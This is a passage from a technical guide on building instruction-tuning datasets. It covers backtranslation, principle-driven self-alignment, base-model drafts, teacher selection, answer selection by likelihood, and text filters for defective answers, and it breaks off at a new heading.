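The answers were the weakest part of Self-Instruct, and one remedy is to use answers written by people. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) assumed that the web already contains many good answers to questions nobody has written down, so they had a model write the questions. The name comes from machine translation, where a model produces source sentences for existing text in the target language.

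"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" started with a base model, Meta's LLaMA, and 3,200 highly rated English examples from OpenAssistant. It used these to train two models, a backward model that predicts the prompt from the answer and a forward model that predicts the answer from the prompt. It then extracted 502,133 passages from web pages, each the text under a heading and between 600 and 3,000 characters long, and used the backward model to write a prompt for each one.

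In many of the pairs, the prompt and the passage match poorly. In one, the passage is a sports-coaching business's description of its programme, and the backward model wrote a prompt in which the owner asks what to include in materials for parents. The passage could be used in those materials, but it does not recommend anything.

The forward model graded every pair from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues trained a better model on the top pairs plus the original 3,200, had it grade all the pairs again, and trained once more. The final selection had 41,821 pairs, about 8 per cent of the total. Each training prompt included a sentence indicating whether the answer was in the style of an assistant or came from the web. These sentences appear to help. With both in the prompt at test time, the model won 66.5 per cent of comparisons, against 60.0 per cent for a model trained and tested without them, though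 each figure has a wide margin of error of about three points.

The method worked only with grading. When Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on ungraded pairs, adding more of them brought no improvement. With the top-graded pairs, performance rose steadily as the data grew. This is consistent with Self-Instruct, where training on noisy data got GPT-3 to answer instructions it had hardly answered before, because Li and colleagues tested whether more noisy data improves a model that has already learned to answer. The selected pairs from web text did no better alone than the human-written OpenAssistant data. The large gain came from combining the two, so the human examples were still needed.

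The grader was surprisingly poor. A researcher labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged 20 per cent of them good. The first grader found only 9 per cent of the good pairs. About 44 per cent of its picks were good, but this figure is rough because it picked only about ten pairs. The second grader found 44 per cent of the good pairs, and 52 per cent of its picks were good. GPT-4 found 92 per cent, and 88 per cent of its picks were good. Yet models trained on 100 examples from the first grader, the second grader and GPT-4 won 35.7, 37.7 and 41.0 per cent of comparisons with an OpenAI model, respectively, with errors of about three points. A selection that is only half good can apparently be useful, provided it is clearly better than the pool it came from.

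With the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as its base, the finished model, Humpback, beat the same OpenAI model in 83.7 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. LIMA, trained from the same base on 1,000 examples, won 62.7 per cent, and Guanaco, trained on 9,000 OpenAssistant examples, won 71.8 per cent. Vicuna, a 33-billion-parameter model trained on ChatGPT conversations, did better than Humpback, at 89.0 per cent. Humpback could not produce good answers to requests for unusual formats, such as pictures made of text characters, which a model is unlikely to learn from passages of web prose.

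A later experiment suggests a grader that does not need to follow instructions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath*, generated several prompts for each passage and kept the one under which the passage was least surprising:

$$I^{*} = \arg\min_{I} \ \mathrm{ppl}(O \mid I)$$

Here *O* is the passage, *I* is a candidate prompt and ppl is the perplexity. On a test of long-form writing, this choice raised the student's score from 18.0 to 21.0. An untuned LLaMA with 7 billion parameters computed the perplexities about as well as tuned versions did. A base model's training prepares it to measure how well a text follows from a prompt, so using it this way may be better than asking it for a mark out of five.

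The experiment also shows the limits of each method. The same small LLaMA could not write good Self-Instruct data from examples in the prompt. Even after Wang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it for this, it produced only 30 usable instances an hour on one processor, so 13,500 would take about 19 days. Writing prompts for existing passages worked after training on just 175 seed examples, but it worked badly for very short answers, because an answer such as "B" does not narrow down the question the way a passage about volcanoes does. For these, the backward model needed 13,500 training examples and the perplexity filter to match human-written instructions.

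*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) adopts the backward model and the grading as the first steps of a longer procedure, and also treats the grading as critical.

### Answering under rules that are then removed

Backtranslation can only supply answers that someone has already published. It is a poor way to teach a model to decline a dangerous request or admit that its knowledge is out of date, because web pages rarely contain either kind of answer. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a base model write such answers by putting rules in its prompt.

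Sun and colleagues had the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA write 267,597 prompts using Self-Instruct. They then listed 20 kinds of question that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those needing legal expertise or real-time information. LLaMA proposed topics for each kind and wrote another 99,121 prompts about them.

To answer these, the model received a text of about 1,800 tokens with five worked examples and 16 principles on matters such as ethics, candour and out-of-date knowledge. In each example, the assistant first notes which principles apply and then replies. When asked who the US president is in 2025, for instance, the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and lists the principles on helpfulness, candour and out-of-date knowledge. It then replies that it cannot predict the answer and gives what it does know. LLaMA continued the pattern for each new prompt, and 258,878 prompts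 with answers remained after filtering.

The model was then trained on only the prompts and final replies, without the principles, worked examples or notes, so it had to learn to produce such replies without those instructions. Because the trained model doesn't need the principles in its prompt, each use takes some 1,700 fewer input tokens. Sun and colleagues found that it did better on their benchmarks than the original model with the principles in its prompt.

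The first version of Dromedary answered too briefly and sometimes recited an encyclopedia passage without addressing the question. The researchers repeated the process with a prompt asking for detailed answers, then trained LLaMA on 358,777 of the longer replies to get the final model.

| | LLaMA | First version | Dromedary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the less harmful of two answers | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
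| Chooses the more helpful answer | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Chooses the more honest answer | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Writes truthful answers | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Writes answers both truthful and informative | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The first three rows come from a test with only about 50 questions in each category, so the gain of 0.20 in harmlessness means roughly ten more questions right. The last two rows come from TruthfulQA, where the share of truthful answers rose by 0.17 but the share that were both truthful and informative rose by only 0.04. Much of the apparent gain in truthfulness must therefore have come from answers that avoided falsehoods by saying little. A curator who writes rules about candour and caution should measure whether answers are informative as well as truthful.

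Sun and colleagues report that humans contributed fewer than 300 lines, made up of 195 seed prompts, the 16 principles and the five examples. This count excludes 910 examples, adapted from the Vicuna project, that teach the model what to say about its identity. The researchers did not test which principles mattered, and they left human evaluation for later work.

The ranking of the three methods depends heavily on the test. *Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath* trained the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on several datasets. GPT-3's Self-Instruct data raised the model's score on Super-NaturalInstructions from 9.9 to 37.6 but lowered its score on long-form writing from 13.2 to 10.5. Dromedary's data raised the Super-NaturalInstructions score only slightly, to 11.6, but raised the long-form score to 18.7. Reference answers in the long-form test are about fifty times as long as those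 in Super-NaturalInstructions, so the length of the training answers may explain most of these differences.

### How developers use these methods in 2025 and 2026

All three procedures are still in use, but an instruct model now usually does the writing. *SEDI-INSTRUCT* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes Self-Instruct itself as a method that calls ChatGPT. It reports that Self-Instruct has to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, and that most of the discarded ones are too similar to instructions already in the pool. *Evolution without Large Models* (2025) generates data from written task principles with two small models that other developers had already tuned, Zephyr-7B-Beta and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The Tülu 3 and Apertus teams also used tuned models to write new answers. The 10 per cent gain from InstructGPT's answers in 2022 had already suggested that instruct models write better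 ones.

Many papers use "base model" for whatever model the training starts from, which can mislead readers. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) say in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* that the base model writes its own training data, but that model is the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct. Their method still clearly descends from Self-Instruct. For each school mathematics problem, they give the model four worked examples of one strategy, such as working backward, and sample 128 solutions. A program keeps the solutions with the correct final answer, and a separate reward model picks the one that follows the strategy best.

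Training on up to 64 such solutions per problem barely changed the model's average accuracy on a single attempt, which went from 11.1 to 11.5 per cent. The benefit appeared after reinforcement learning, when the model, given 64 attempts per problem, did between 2.3 and 6.6 per cent better on six benchmarks than one that had gone straight to reinforcement learning. Because the problems have known answers, this procedure can discard wrong solutions, which Self-Instruct could not do.

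Backtranslation also has a version for code. According to *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), early datasets such as Code Alpaca used Self-Instruct with a stronger model, while the later OSS-Instruct gives a model a piece of open-source code and has it write an instruction to match. As with web passages, the existing code adds variety that the model would not produce on its own.

A few researchers still try to avoid tuned models altogether. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) needs neither seed examples nor an outside teacher model, and takes its training signal from unlabelled text. The approach suits teams that have no teacher model whose terms allow training on its outputs, or that work in a language with few human-written examples. Other teams have little reason to accept a 58 per cent rate of correct answers when better models are easy to get.

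### Finding the usual failures in 200 outputs

Reading 200 outputs takes about a day and finds most of the common problems. If a defect affects a share *p* of the pool, the chance that a random sample of 200 contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This is 87 per cent for a defect in one example out of a hundred, and 18 per cent for one in a thousand. If the reader finds no cases, the true rate is probably below 1.5 per cent, but that could still mean over 1,200 examples in a set the size of Wang and colleagues'. The sample should come from the raw output, before any filtering, with each item shown beside its full prompt.

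**Running on** occurs when the model finishes an answer and then invents the next task. In Wang and colleagues' evaluation, one model correctly completed a saying about two infinite things and then wrote several lines beginning "Input:" with an unrelated quotation. Signs of this problem in the sample are labels such as "Task:" or "Input:" inside an answer, and answers that end mid-sentence at exactly the length limit. The usual remedy is to stop generation when such a label appears. Answers that hit the length limit should be excluded, since a model trained on them may learn to stop mid-sentence.

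Base-model outputs may copy the worked examples in the prompt. One of Self-Instruct's examples is an email declining a job, with placeholders in square brackets for the names. When someone asked the trained model for a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, it wrote a letter to "[Manager]" asking how the onboarding process works. We can't prove that the letter came from that example, but a reader with the prompts can count how many of the 200 outputs share an example's opening words, placeholders or layout, and can also compare their lengths. For the second Dromedary, Sun and colleagues changed the style of the worked examples and moved to a newer base model, and no longer needed the extra training for longer answers.

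**Favouring common tasks.** Wang and colleagues expected most of their gains to fall on tasks that are frequent in pretraining text. A reader can label each of the 200 outputs with a task type and a topic, then compare the counts with a list of what the model is supposed to do. If half are short essays and advice, the imbalance will be obvious. A task type missing from the sample may still be in the pool, because a type that makes up one in 200 of the pool is absent from 37 per cent of samples this size. One should search the whole pool before concluding that it has no examples of a rare task.

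A random sample of a base model's outputs is a poor way to detect skewed labels. About 22 per cent of Self-Instruct's instructions are classification tasks, so 200 outputs would include about 44 classification examples, nearly all from different tasks and so too few per task to show a skew. Generating 40 inputs for each of five classification tasks works better. If a task has two labels that should be equally common, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tries.

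Social bias also needs a targeted sample, because few outputs mention people in any detail. A search for occupations or nationalities will find 200 that do, and the reader can then note who holds which job and how the text describes them. A benchmark can't replace this reading. Li and colleagues found that Humpback recognised biased sentences 60 per cent of the time and LLaMA 50 per cent, although Humpback did worse than LLaMA on gender. They add that recognising a biased sentence does not make a model less likely to write one.

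## Choosing which model's answers to train on

The answers in a dataset need not come from the same source as the prompts, and there are five kinds of source to choose from. The base model is cheap and using it requires nobody's permission, but many of its answers are wrong. An instruct model makes fewer mistakes but repeats itself more. A stronger outside teacher may supply knowledge that the student lacks, though its developer's terms may forbid this use. People can answer prompts that no model answers reliably, but they are slow and expensive. Finally, a base model can draft an answer and an instruct model can correct it.

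Several experiments since 2024 have found that a weaker teacher model can produce a better student than a stronger one. Some evidence also supports using the strongest available model. When a later version of InstructGPT rewrote Self-Instruct's answers, training on the rewrites produced a better student.

### A base model's draft, corrected by an instruct model

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) combines base and instruct models because their strengths differ. For school mathematics, the base model (Llama 3.1 70B) receives a short description of such problems, three worked examples and a line marking the start of another, and writes a new problem and its answer. An instruct model then revises each problem separately, with instructions to correct errors, remove ambiguity and match the style of the examples without changing the theme.

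Zhu and colleagues measured variety by embedding every problem and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.313 for the base model's problems and 0.421 for those from the instruct version of the same model. The instruct model's problems were less varied even though it ran at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled.

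The base model's problems were individually worse than the instruct model's. GPT-4o saw one generated problem alongside three real ones and had to pick out the poor one. It missed 51 per cent of the instruct model's problems and 44 per cent of the base model's, while random guessing would miss 75 per cent. After the instruct model corrected the base model's problems, GPT-4o missed 54 per cent of them, and their average similarity stayed about the same, at 0.305.

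Zhu and colleagues then trained a small student, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on 1,000 problems from each source, using rank-8 LoRA. They tested it on 500 GSM8K questions.

| Source of the problems and answers | Mean similarity | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | – | 21.8% |
| Instruct model | 0.421 | 17.8% or 22.4% |
| Base model | 0.313 | 22.4% |
| Instruct draft, corrected by the instruct model | 0.422 | 25.4% |
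| Base draft, corrected by the instruct model | 0.305 | 29.8% |
| Instruct draft, corrected by GPT-4o | 0.421 | 30.8% |
| Base draft, corrected by GPT-4o | 0.302 | 35.8% |

The paper gives two scores for the instruct model's data, 17.8 and 22.4. Its headline improvement of 101 per cent comes from comparing 35.8 with 17.8. If 22.4 is used instead, the improvement is 60 per cent, and the uncorrected base data has no advantage over the instruct data.

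More varied drafts seem to have helped only once their mistakes were corrected. Replacing instruct drafts with the more varied base drafts added 4.4 points when Llama corrected them and 5.0 when GPT-4o did. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so neither gain is convincing alone, but the two are consistent. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o as the corrector added 5.4 points with instruct drafts and 6.0 with base drafts, so a better corrector mattered at least as much as more varied drafts.

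Prompting an instruct model for variety is a simpler alternative, but it mostly fell short. When GPT-4o wrote mathematics problems under different personas, the average similarity dropped to 0.308, slightly below the base model's, but Zhu and colleagues found that the personas mainly changed the flavour text around the problems. A curator who relies on embeddings can easily mistake this for real variety. Counting categories is more reliable. When the models wrote messages for online discussion groups and chose one of 20 groups for each message, 500 messages from the base model covered 19 groups. The instruct model covered 14 according to the paper's text, or 12 according to a figure caption.

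The base model's outputs were less varied than the instruct model's on one coding task, which was to write exercises where the reader predicts a program's output from a description and a test input. Average similarity between exercises was about 0.47 for the base model and 0.39 for the instruct model, because the base model kept repeating phrases from the three examples in its prompt. This copying also inflated its quality score, since the copied text came from real exercises. With 70-billion-parameter models, a student trained on the corrected base-model drafts reached 25.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 26.0 per cent for one trained on the instruct model's data. With 8-billion-parameter models, the corrected drafts did help, raising accuracy to 28.1 per cent from 20.6 per cent with the instruct model's data.

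The results on other tasks were also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On a test of only 100 medical questions, the student scored 63 per cent when trained on base drafts corrected by GPT-4o and 73 per cent when trained on data from the instruct model alone.

In all of these experiments the base model wrote both the questions and the answers, and its main contribution was probably the variety of its questions. Someone who already has 100,000 prompts from real users has less to gain from base-model drafts than someone starting with three examples.

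### Keeping the answer that the student finds most likely

If several models have answered the same prompt, the student can help to choose between them. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, propose a rule called GRAPE. It keeps the answer to which the student's own base model gives the highest probability:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{R}(x)} P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

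Here *x* is the prompt and R(*x*) is the set of candidate answers. The argument for choosing answers close to what the base model would write is that pretraining produces broad, robust abilities, and a small fine-tuning set can distort them. Such answers should distort those abilities least.

Suppose the prompt asks for the price of a $20 shirt after a 15% discount, and three models answer correctly. The losses below are invented.

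| Candidate | Tokens | Average loss | Total loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "It costs 17 dollars." | 7 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.0018 |
| B. "15 per cent of 20 is 3, and 20 − 3 = 17. It costs 17 dollars." | 24 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 0.00007 |
| C. "Let p be the reduced price. Then p = 20 × (1 − 0.15) = 17." | 25 | 1.1 | 27.5 | about 10⁻¹² |

The formula picks A only because A is short, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. B has by far the lowest average loss per token, and it also shows the working. A curator whose candidates differ much in length should compare average losses, or the rule will favor short answers. The rule also can't detect errors, and a common misconception may be the most likely answer, so the curator has to remove wrong answers before applying it.

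In their controlled test, Zhang and colleagues used about 80,800 prompts on mathematics, code and logic. They collected answers from several models and filtered them for correctness. They then compared GRAPE's choices with answers from the strongest model in the pool, Llama 3.1 405B, and with three times as many answers chosen at random. The scores are averages over nine measurements.

| Student | Answers from Llama 3.1 405B | Three times as many random answers | GRAPE |
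|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE gave the best results with every student model. But its answers came from several models, while the 405B answers came from one, so some of the advantage could be due to using several models.

A second experiment separates the two. It used 350,400 prompts from the Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 data that already had at least two different answers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 when trained on GRAPE's choices, 32.8 on random choices from the same pool, and 30.8 on the least likely answers. (The table labels that last row "Highest", apparently by mistake.) The order was the same for Mistral and Qwen. Nearly all of Llama's gain over random choice came from mathematics, programming and a chat benchmark, while its scores on two tests of knowledge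 and general reasoning rose by about one point each.

The rule evidently works, but why it works is less certain. Zhang and colleagues point out that training on likely answers changed the model's weights less than training on unlikely ones, though the difference was under half a per cent.

GRAPE also takes little compute, because the student model only has to process each candidate once. It helped even when all candidates came from a single teacher. With ten answers per prompt from Qwen2.5 72B, choosing the answer most likely under a Mistral student raised that student's score on the chat benchmark from 25.8 to 28.1.

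### The strongest teacher is not always the best

Doubts about imitation began with a different question: whether a weak model could catch up with a strong one by copying it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations, many of them from ShareGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

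The models trained on ChatGPT's answers had mostly learned its style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also gave a list 13 per cent of the time before this training, and the most heavily trained model did so 81 per cent of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list in 83 per cent of cases. One trained model's answer about a reinforcement-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

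Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, the same LLaMA scored 27. Some of this difference surely comes from format, because the test requires an exact match, which favours a model trained to reply in a few words over one trained to chat. Gudibande and colleagues showed that a modest amount of broad conversation does not fill gaps in a weak base model's knowledge. Even allowing for format, the result from narrow imitation doesn't support the stronger reading of their paper's title, that a student model can learn only style from a teacher.

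A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 prompts and trained five small base models on the results. Llama 3.1 70B was a better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B, and Gemma 2 9B was better than Gemma 2 27B with almost every student. Teachers from the student's own family had an advantage. For example, Gemma 2 2B did best with answers from its own instruct version.

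The choice of teacher made a large difference. On a second set of prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Llama student averaged 16.2 on two chat benchmarks when trained on answers from Qwen2.5 72B, 14.9 with Gemma 2 9B, 8.9 with Llama 3.1 70B and 5.7 with GPT-4. Choosing among one teacher's answers mattered far less. The same student scored 13.9 when trained on the answers a reward model rated best of five from Gemma 2 9B, and 12.0 when trained on the worst.

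GPT-4's last place may partly reflect answer length. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the judges, which were also GPT models, preferred longer ones. Only one of the two benchmarks corrected for length. A curator who wanted concise answers could reasonably have ranked these teachers differently.

*OpenThoughts* (2025), a project to find good recipes for reasoning data, compared DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B as teachers, and its result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. DeepSeek-R1 was the stronger model on several tests, by 23 points on one of them, but models trained on QwQ-32B's answers did better, by an average of 1.9 per cent in code and 2.6 per cent in mathematics.

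Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, compared nine teachers using only the questions that all nine had answered correctly, so every student trained on the same questions with correct answers. The more accurate teachers still did not consistently produce the more accurate students. When a weaker teacher produced a better student in this comparison, the reason could not be that it had made fewer mistakes on the training questions.

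Xu and colleagues explain such results by analogy: a college textbook is of little use to a child in primary school. Gudibande and colleagues suggest instead that training on answers with facts the student model never learned in pretraining may teach it to guess. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper tests its own directly.

Hu and colleagues turned the idea of fit into a selection method. They estimate how large a change each correct answer would require of the current student:

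$$S = (1-\lambda)\, d_A^2\, \lVert \mu_A \rVert^2 + \lambda\, d_A d_Q\, (\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q)$$

Here *d* is the student's average loss and μ is the average of its normalized internal vectors, both taken over the answer's tokens for A and the question's tokens for Q. The weight λ balances the two terms. An answer scores high when the student's loss on it is high and its tokens would all change the student's weights in similar directions. For each question, the method draws at random from the lowest-scoring fifth of the answers. It then trains the student and scores all the answers again. Always taking the lowest-scoring answer worked less well. With answers from up to 30 teachers, the method beat the best competing method by 3.2 to 3.5 points on average for three sizes of Qwen2.5. All the students were already instruct models, and the main table has no random baseline.

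Selection by perplexity did very badly in the same table, averaging 31.5 for the largest student against 60.3 for the new method. This may not count against GRAPE, which also relies on probability. Across candidate answers, the perplexity ranking had a correlation of −0.84 with the ranking by actual gradient size (how strongly training on an answer would change the weights), while the new score had a correlation of +0.84. The opposite signs suggest that the perplexity baseline was choosing the answers to which the student gave the *lowest* probability. However, Hu and colleagues say they tried both directions for scores of this kind, so the question stays open until somebody compares GRAPE and the new method directly.

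### When strength does help

Some evidence favors strong teachers. In *Ministral 3* (2026), on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, the students benefited from the more capable Mistral Medium 3.1 in post-training, although in pretraining they learned more from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. Mistral also found that a preference-tuned teacher was better than one with only supervised training, and that the advantage remained after the student's own preference tuning. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also found that strengthening a teacher can make the student worse in pretraining, but this is only weak evidence about instruction tuning.

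Two other results also favour stronger models. GPT-4o worked well as a corrector in BARE, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 clearly beat the 7-billion-parameter version in Xu and colleagues' comparison. All of this evidence would make sense if strength matters mainly for getting answers right. A teacher has to be good enough to solve the prompts, but beyond that, its benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether a particular student will learn from it. When only the strongest model can solve the prompts, it is the only suitable teacher.

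The safest way to choose a teacher is to run a small trial. One can collect answers to a few thousand prompts from each permitted teacher, remove the wrong ones, and train the student separately on each teacher's set and on a set with a randomly chosen teacher for each prompt. The sets should have the same prompts and similar answer lengths. If even this takes too much compute, *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) proposes choosing the teacher whose answers have the lowest average loss under the pretrained student, measured only on their early tokens. Earlier methods need complete reasoning traces from every teacher, which can run to thousands of tokens each. The trial will not reveal everything, since a student can also pick up traits from its teacher that no reader would notice in the answers.

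### Training on a model's own output, again and again

Taken to its extreme, the idea of fit would mean training the student on its own answers, since a model assigns high probability to its own typical output. Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this. They fine-tuned a base model on solutions from a stronger one, had the fine-tuned model write new solutions to the same kind of problem, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Mistral's accuracy fell from 18.2 to 15.9 per cent, and that of Llemma, a model specialized in mathematics, fell from 26.2 to 23.6 per cent. With a different set of original solutions, Llemma's accuracy fell from 28.1 to 21.4 per cent.

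They attribute the decline to a loss of variety in the solutions. That is likely part of the cause, but the results give only accuracy, which mistakes in the new solutions would also lower. RRV, Dineen and colleagues kept only self-written solutions with correct final answers and saw no decline. Gemma 2 2B's good results with answers from its own instruct version don't contradict the decline either, because Google had trained that version on material the base model had never seen.

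Variety disappears when each round trains on samples from the previous model and loses what is rare. A kind of request that makes up one in 1,000 of a model's outputs can easily be missing from a sample of 1,000, and the next model then gets no examples of it. Always selecting the most likely or most typical text speeds up this loss. Post-training also reduces variety. In BARE, the similarity between outputs was 0.421 for the instruct model and 0.313 for the base model, so a chain of instruct models starts with less variety than a base model.

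Fresh human text limits the damage, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let *p* be the share of some unusual kind of request in what people write, and assume that each round of training on model output preserves 90 per cent of whatever share is left. After seven rounds, less than half of it remains, and eventually it vanishes. If a fifth of the data in every round is fresh human text, the share follows

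$$p_{t+1} = 0.2\,p + 0.8 \times 0.9\,p_t$$

and settles at 0.2*p*/(1 − 0.72), or about 71 per cent of its original value. The 90 per cent is an assumption, and real losses will differ from one kind of request to another. But with any constant rate of loss, the share falls toward zero without human text and stops above zero with it. The direct evidence for mixing in instruction tuning is thinner. Humpback benefited from its human examples, but that experiment had too few rounds to show what happens in the long run.

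Another approach is to rewrite real text instead of generating new text. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) had a model change each real document just enough to meet some requirement, such as containing no personal details. They argue that the result keeps the variety of the original collection because every output starts from a different real document. They also argue more generally that sampling from a fixed model can't produce more information than its training data had.

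Having a model rewrite personal data gives curators of chat logs an alternative to deleting the rows that contain it. On more than 20,000 test sentences, Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrote 99 per cent of the private strings, while a commercial detection service flagged 53 per cent. But about one in five of the numbers Gemini changed was harmless, such as a scientific measurement (a precision of 0.80). In a training set, that could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Rewriting also takes considerable computation, which Jiang and colleagues put at no more than about a third of that needed to train on the same data.

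### Matching the source to the purpose

The suggestions below assume that the terms of every model involved allow its outputs to be used for training. The row on human writers is based more on judgement than on measurement, because none of these studies compared human-written answers with answers from current models.

| Purpose | Source of the answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| General chat, with prompts from real users | A capable instruct model, preferably from the student's family | The student copies the teacher's length and tone |
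| Mathematics and code with checkable answers | Several teachers; remove wrong answers, then choose among those the student finds likely | A preference for short or uniform solutions |
| A new kind of task with only a few examples | Base-model drafts corrected by a strong instruct model | Phrases copied from the examples |
| Specific knowledge that the student lacks | A strong teacher, on prompts that target that knowledge | Confident guessing outside the topics covered |
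| Logs with private or toxic passages | The real text, rewritten by a model | Changes to harmless details |
| A project with no permitted teacher | The student's base model, with human seed tasks and a program that checks answers | Errors, and less variety with each round |
| Matters of policy or taste, or where models are unreliable | People | Cost, and writers who differ from the users |

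## Removing defective answers and test questions

A pool with good prompts and a suitable teacher still has answers that stop mid-sentence, name the wrong company or contain arithmetic errors. It may also include questions from the tests that will later be used to evaluate the model. A text search can find some of these problems in minutes. Others require running code, sampling a model many times or paying a larger model to read each answer. The cheap checks should come first, to avoid paying to verify the mathematics in records that don't parse.

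### Rules that read only the text

These rules come after the licence check and are listed roughly from least to most work. The numbers in them are starting points to adjust after looking at the data.

| Defect | Rule | What the rule wrongly removes |
|---|---|---|
| Broken format | Reject unless user and assistant alternate, no message is empty, and every tool call names a declared tool | Valid conversations in a layout the checker doesn't know |
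| Truncation | Reject answers exactly at the length limit, without an end marker, or with unclosed reasoning | Long answers to hard problems, which could have been completed |
| Missing image or file | Compare the number of file placeholders with the number of files; in text-only data, search for "attached" or "in the picture" | A request for an email that says "my CV is attached" |
| Repetition | Reject if the same 20 words in a row occur more than three times | Songs, tables, some code |
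| Stock refusal | Search the opening for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" | Refusals that were right |
| Another developer's name | Search for a list of companies and models | Answers about those companies, and code that uses their software |
| False identity or date | Search for claims such as "I was trained by" or "my knowledge ends in", then have a model read the matches | Role-play, quotations |

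Deleting truncated answers also makes a dataset easier, because hard problems tend to need the longest answers. Some reasoning traces in OpenThoughts3 had been cut off at a limit of 16,000 tokens. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used the same teacher model to regenerate these traces with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and discarded only the examples that were still incomplete.

Format checks matter most for data in which the assistant uses tools. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) checked that each tool call had valid arguments and a matching, non-empty result. They also found 950,544 blocks of calculator notation in examples that declared no calculator. They removed the blocks and kept the examples, which makes sense when a defect is easy to separate from the rest of the answer.

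A record can pass every format check and still contain text that doesn't belong there. Some captions in a public image dataset included pieces of the prompt used to write them, and the Apertus model sometimes reproduced those instructions after pretraining. Xu and colleagues recommend searching explicitly for prompt fragments. A curator who generates data already has the prompts, so this search takes almost no effort.

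Refusals are harder to filter because good and bad ones open with the same words. An assistant might begin "I'm sorry, but I can't" when someone asks for a nerve-agent recipe and also when someone asks how to kill a Python process. Deleting every answer with that phrase would also remove the refusals that are useful for safety training. It is better to use a phrase search to collect candidates, then have a model or a person read each one with its prompt.

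### What identity filters removed from Olmo 3

Besides checking licences, the rule-based filters for Olmo 3's reasoning data remove examples with incomplete reasoning, wrong answers, mentions of other developers or date cutoffs, excessive repetition, and reasoning that contains too many Chinese characters or reflects Chinese political values. The last rule makes sense because the main teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, come from Chinese companies. Ettinger and colleagues also sorted the data by topic and removed or downsampled WildChat prompts that were irrelevant to the model, such as image requests and bare greetings.

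Ettinger and colleagues published two versions of this dataset, and comparing them shows roughly how much some filters removed. Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, they filtered out answers in which the assistant claimed to be another model, as well as more irrelevant prompts.

| Source | 7B version | 32B version | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 83,054 | 76,209 | 8.2% |
| CoCoNot (requests a model should decline) | 10,227 | 9,549 | 6.6% |
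| WildGuardMix (safety) | 38,315 | 36,673 | 4.3% |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 41,100 | 40,002 | 2.7% |
| Aya (multilingual) | 98,597 | 97,156 | 1.5% |
| Mathematics, science and code (six sets) | 1,626,189 | 1,626,165 | 0.001% |
| Whole dataset | 2,268,468 | 2,253,916 | 0.6% |

The counts combine both filters, but they show that the overall rate of 0.6 per cent is a poor guide to the rate in any one source. False identities and impossible requests are concentrated in chat and safety data, where people address the assistant directly, so a curator with little time should check those sources.

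Removing false claims about the model leaves the data with no description of it, and developers fill this gap in different ways. Both versions of the Olmo set contain 290 prompts about the model's identity. The Apertus 1.5 mixture has no such questions and answers, but roughly 250,000 of its examples refer to Apertus, mostly in the system message. Its conversations never mention a knowledge cutoff, so a developer who trains the model further does not inherit an outdated one.

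### Checking whether an answer is right

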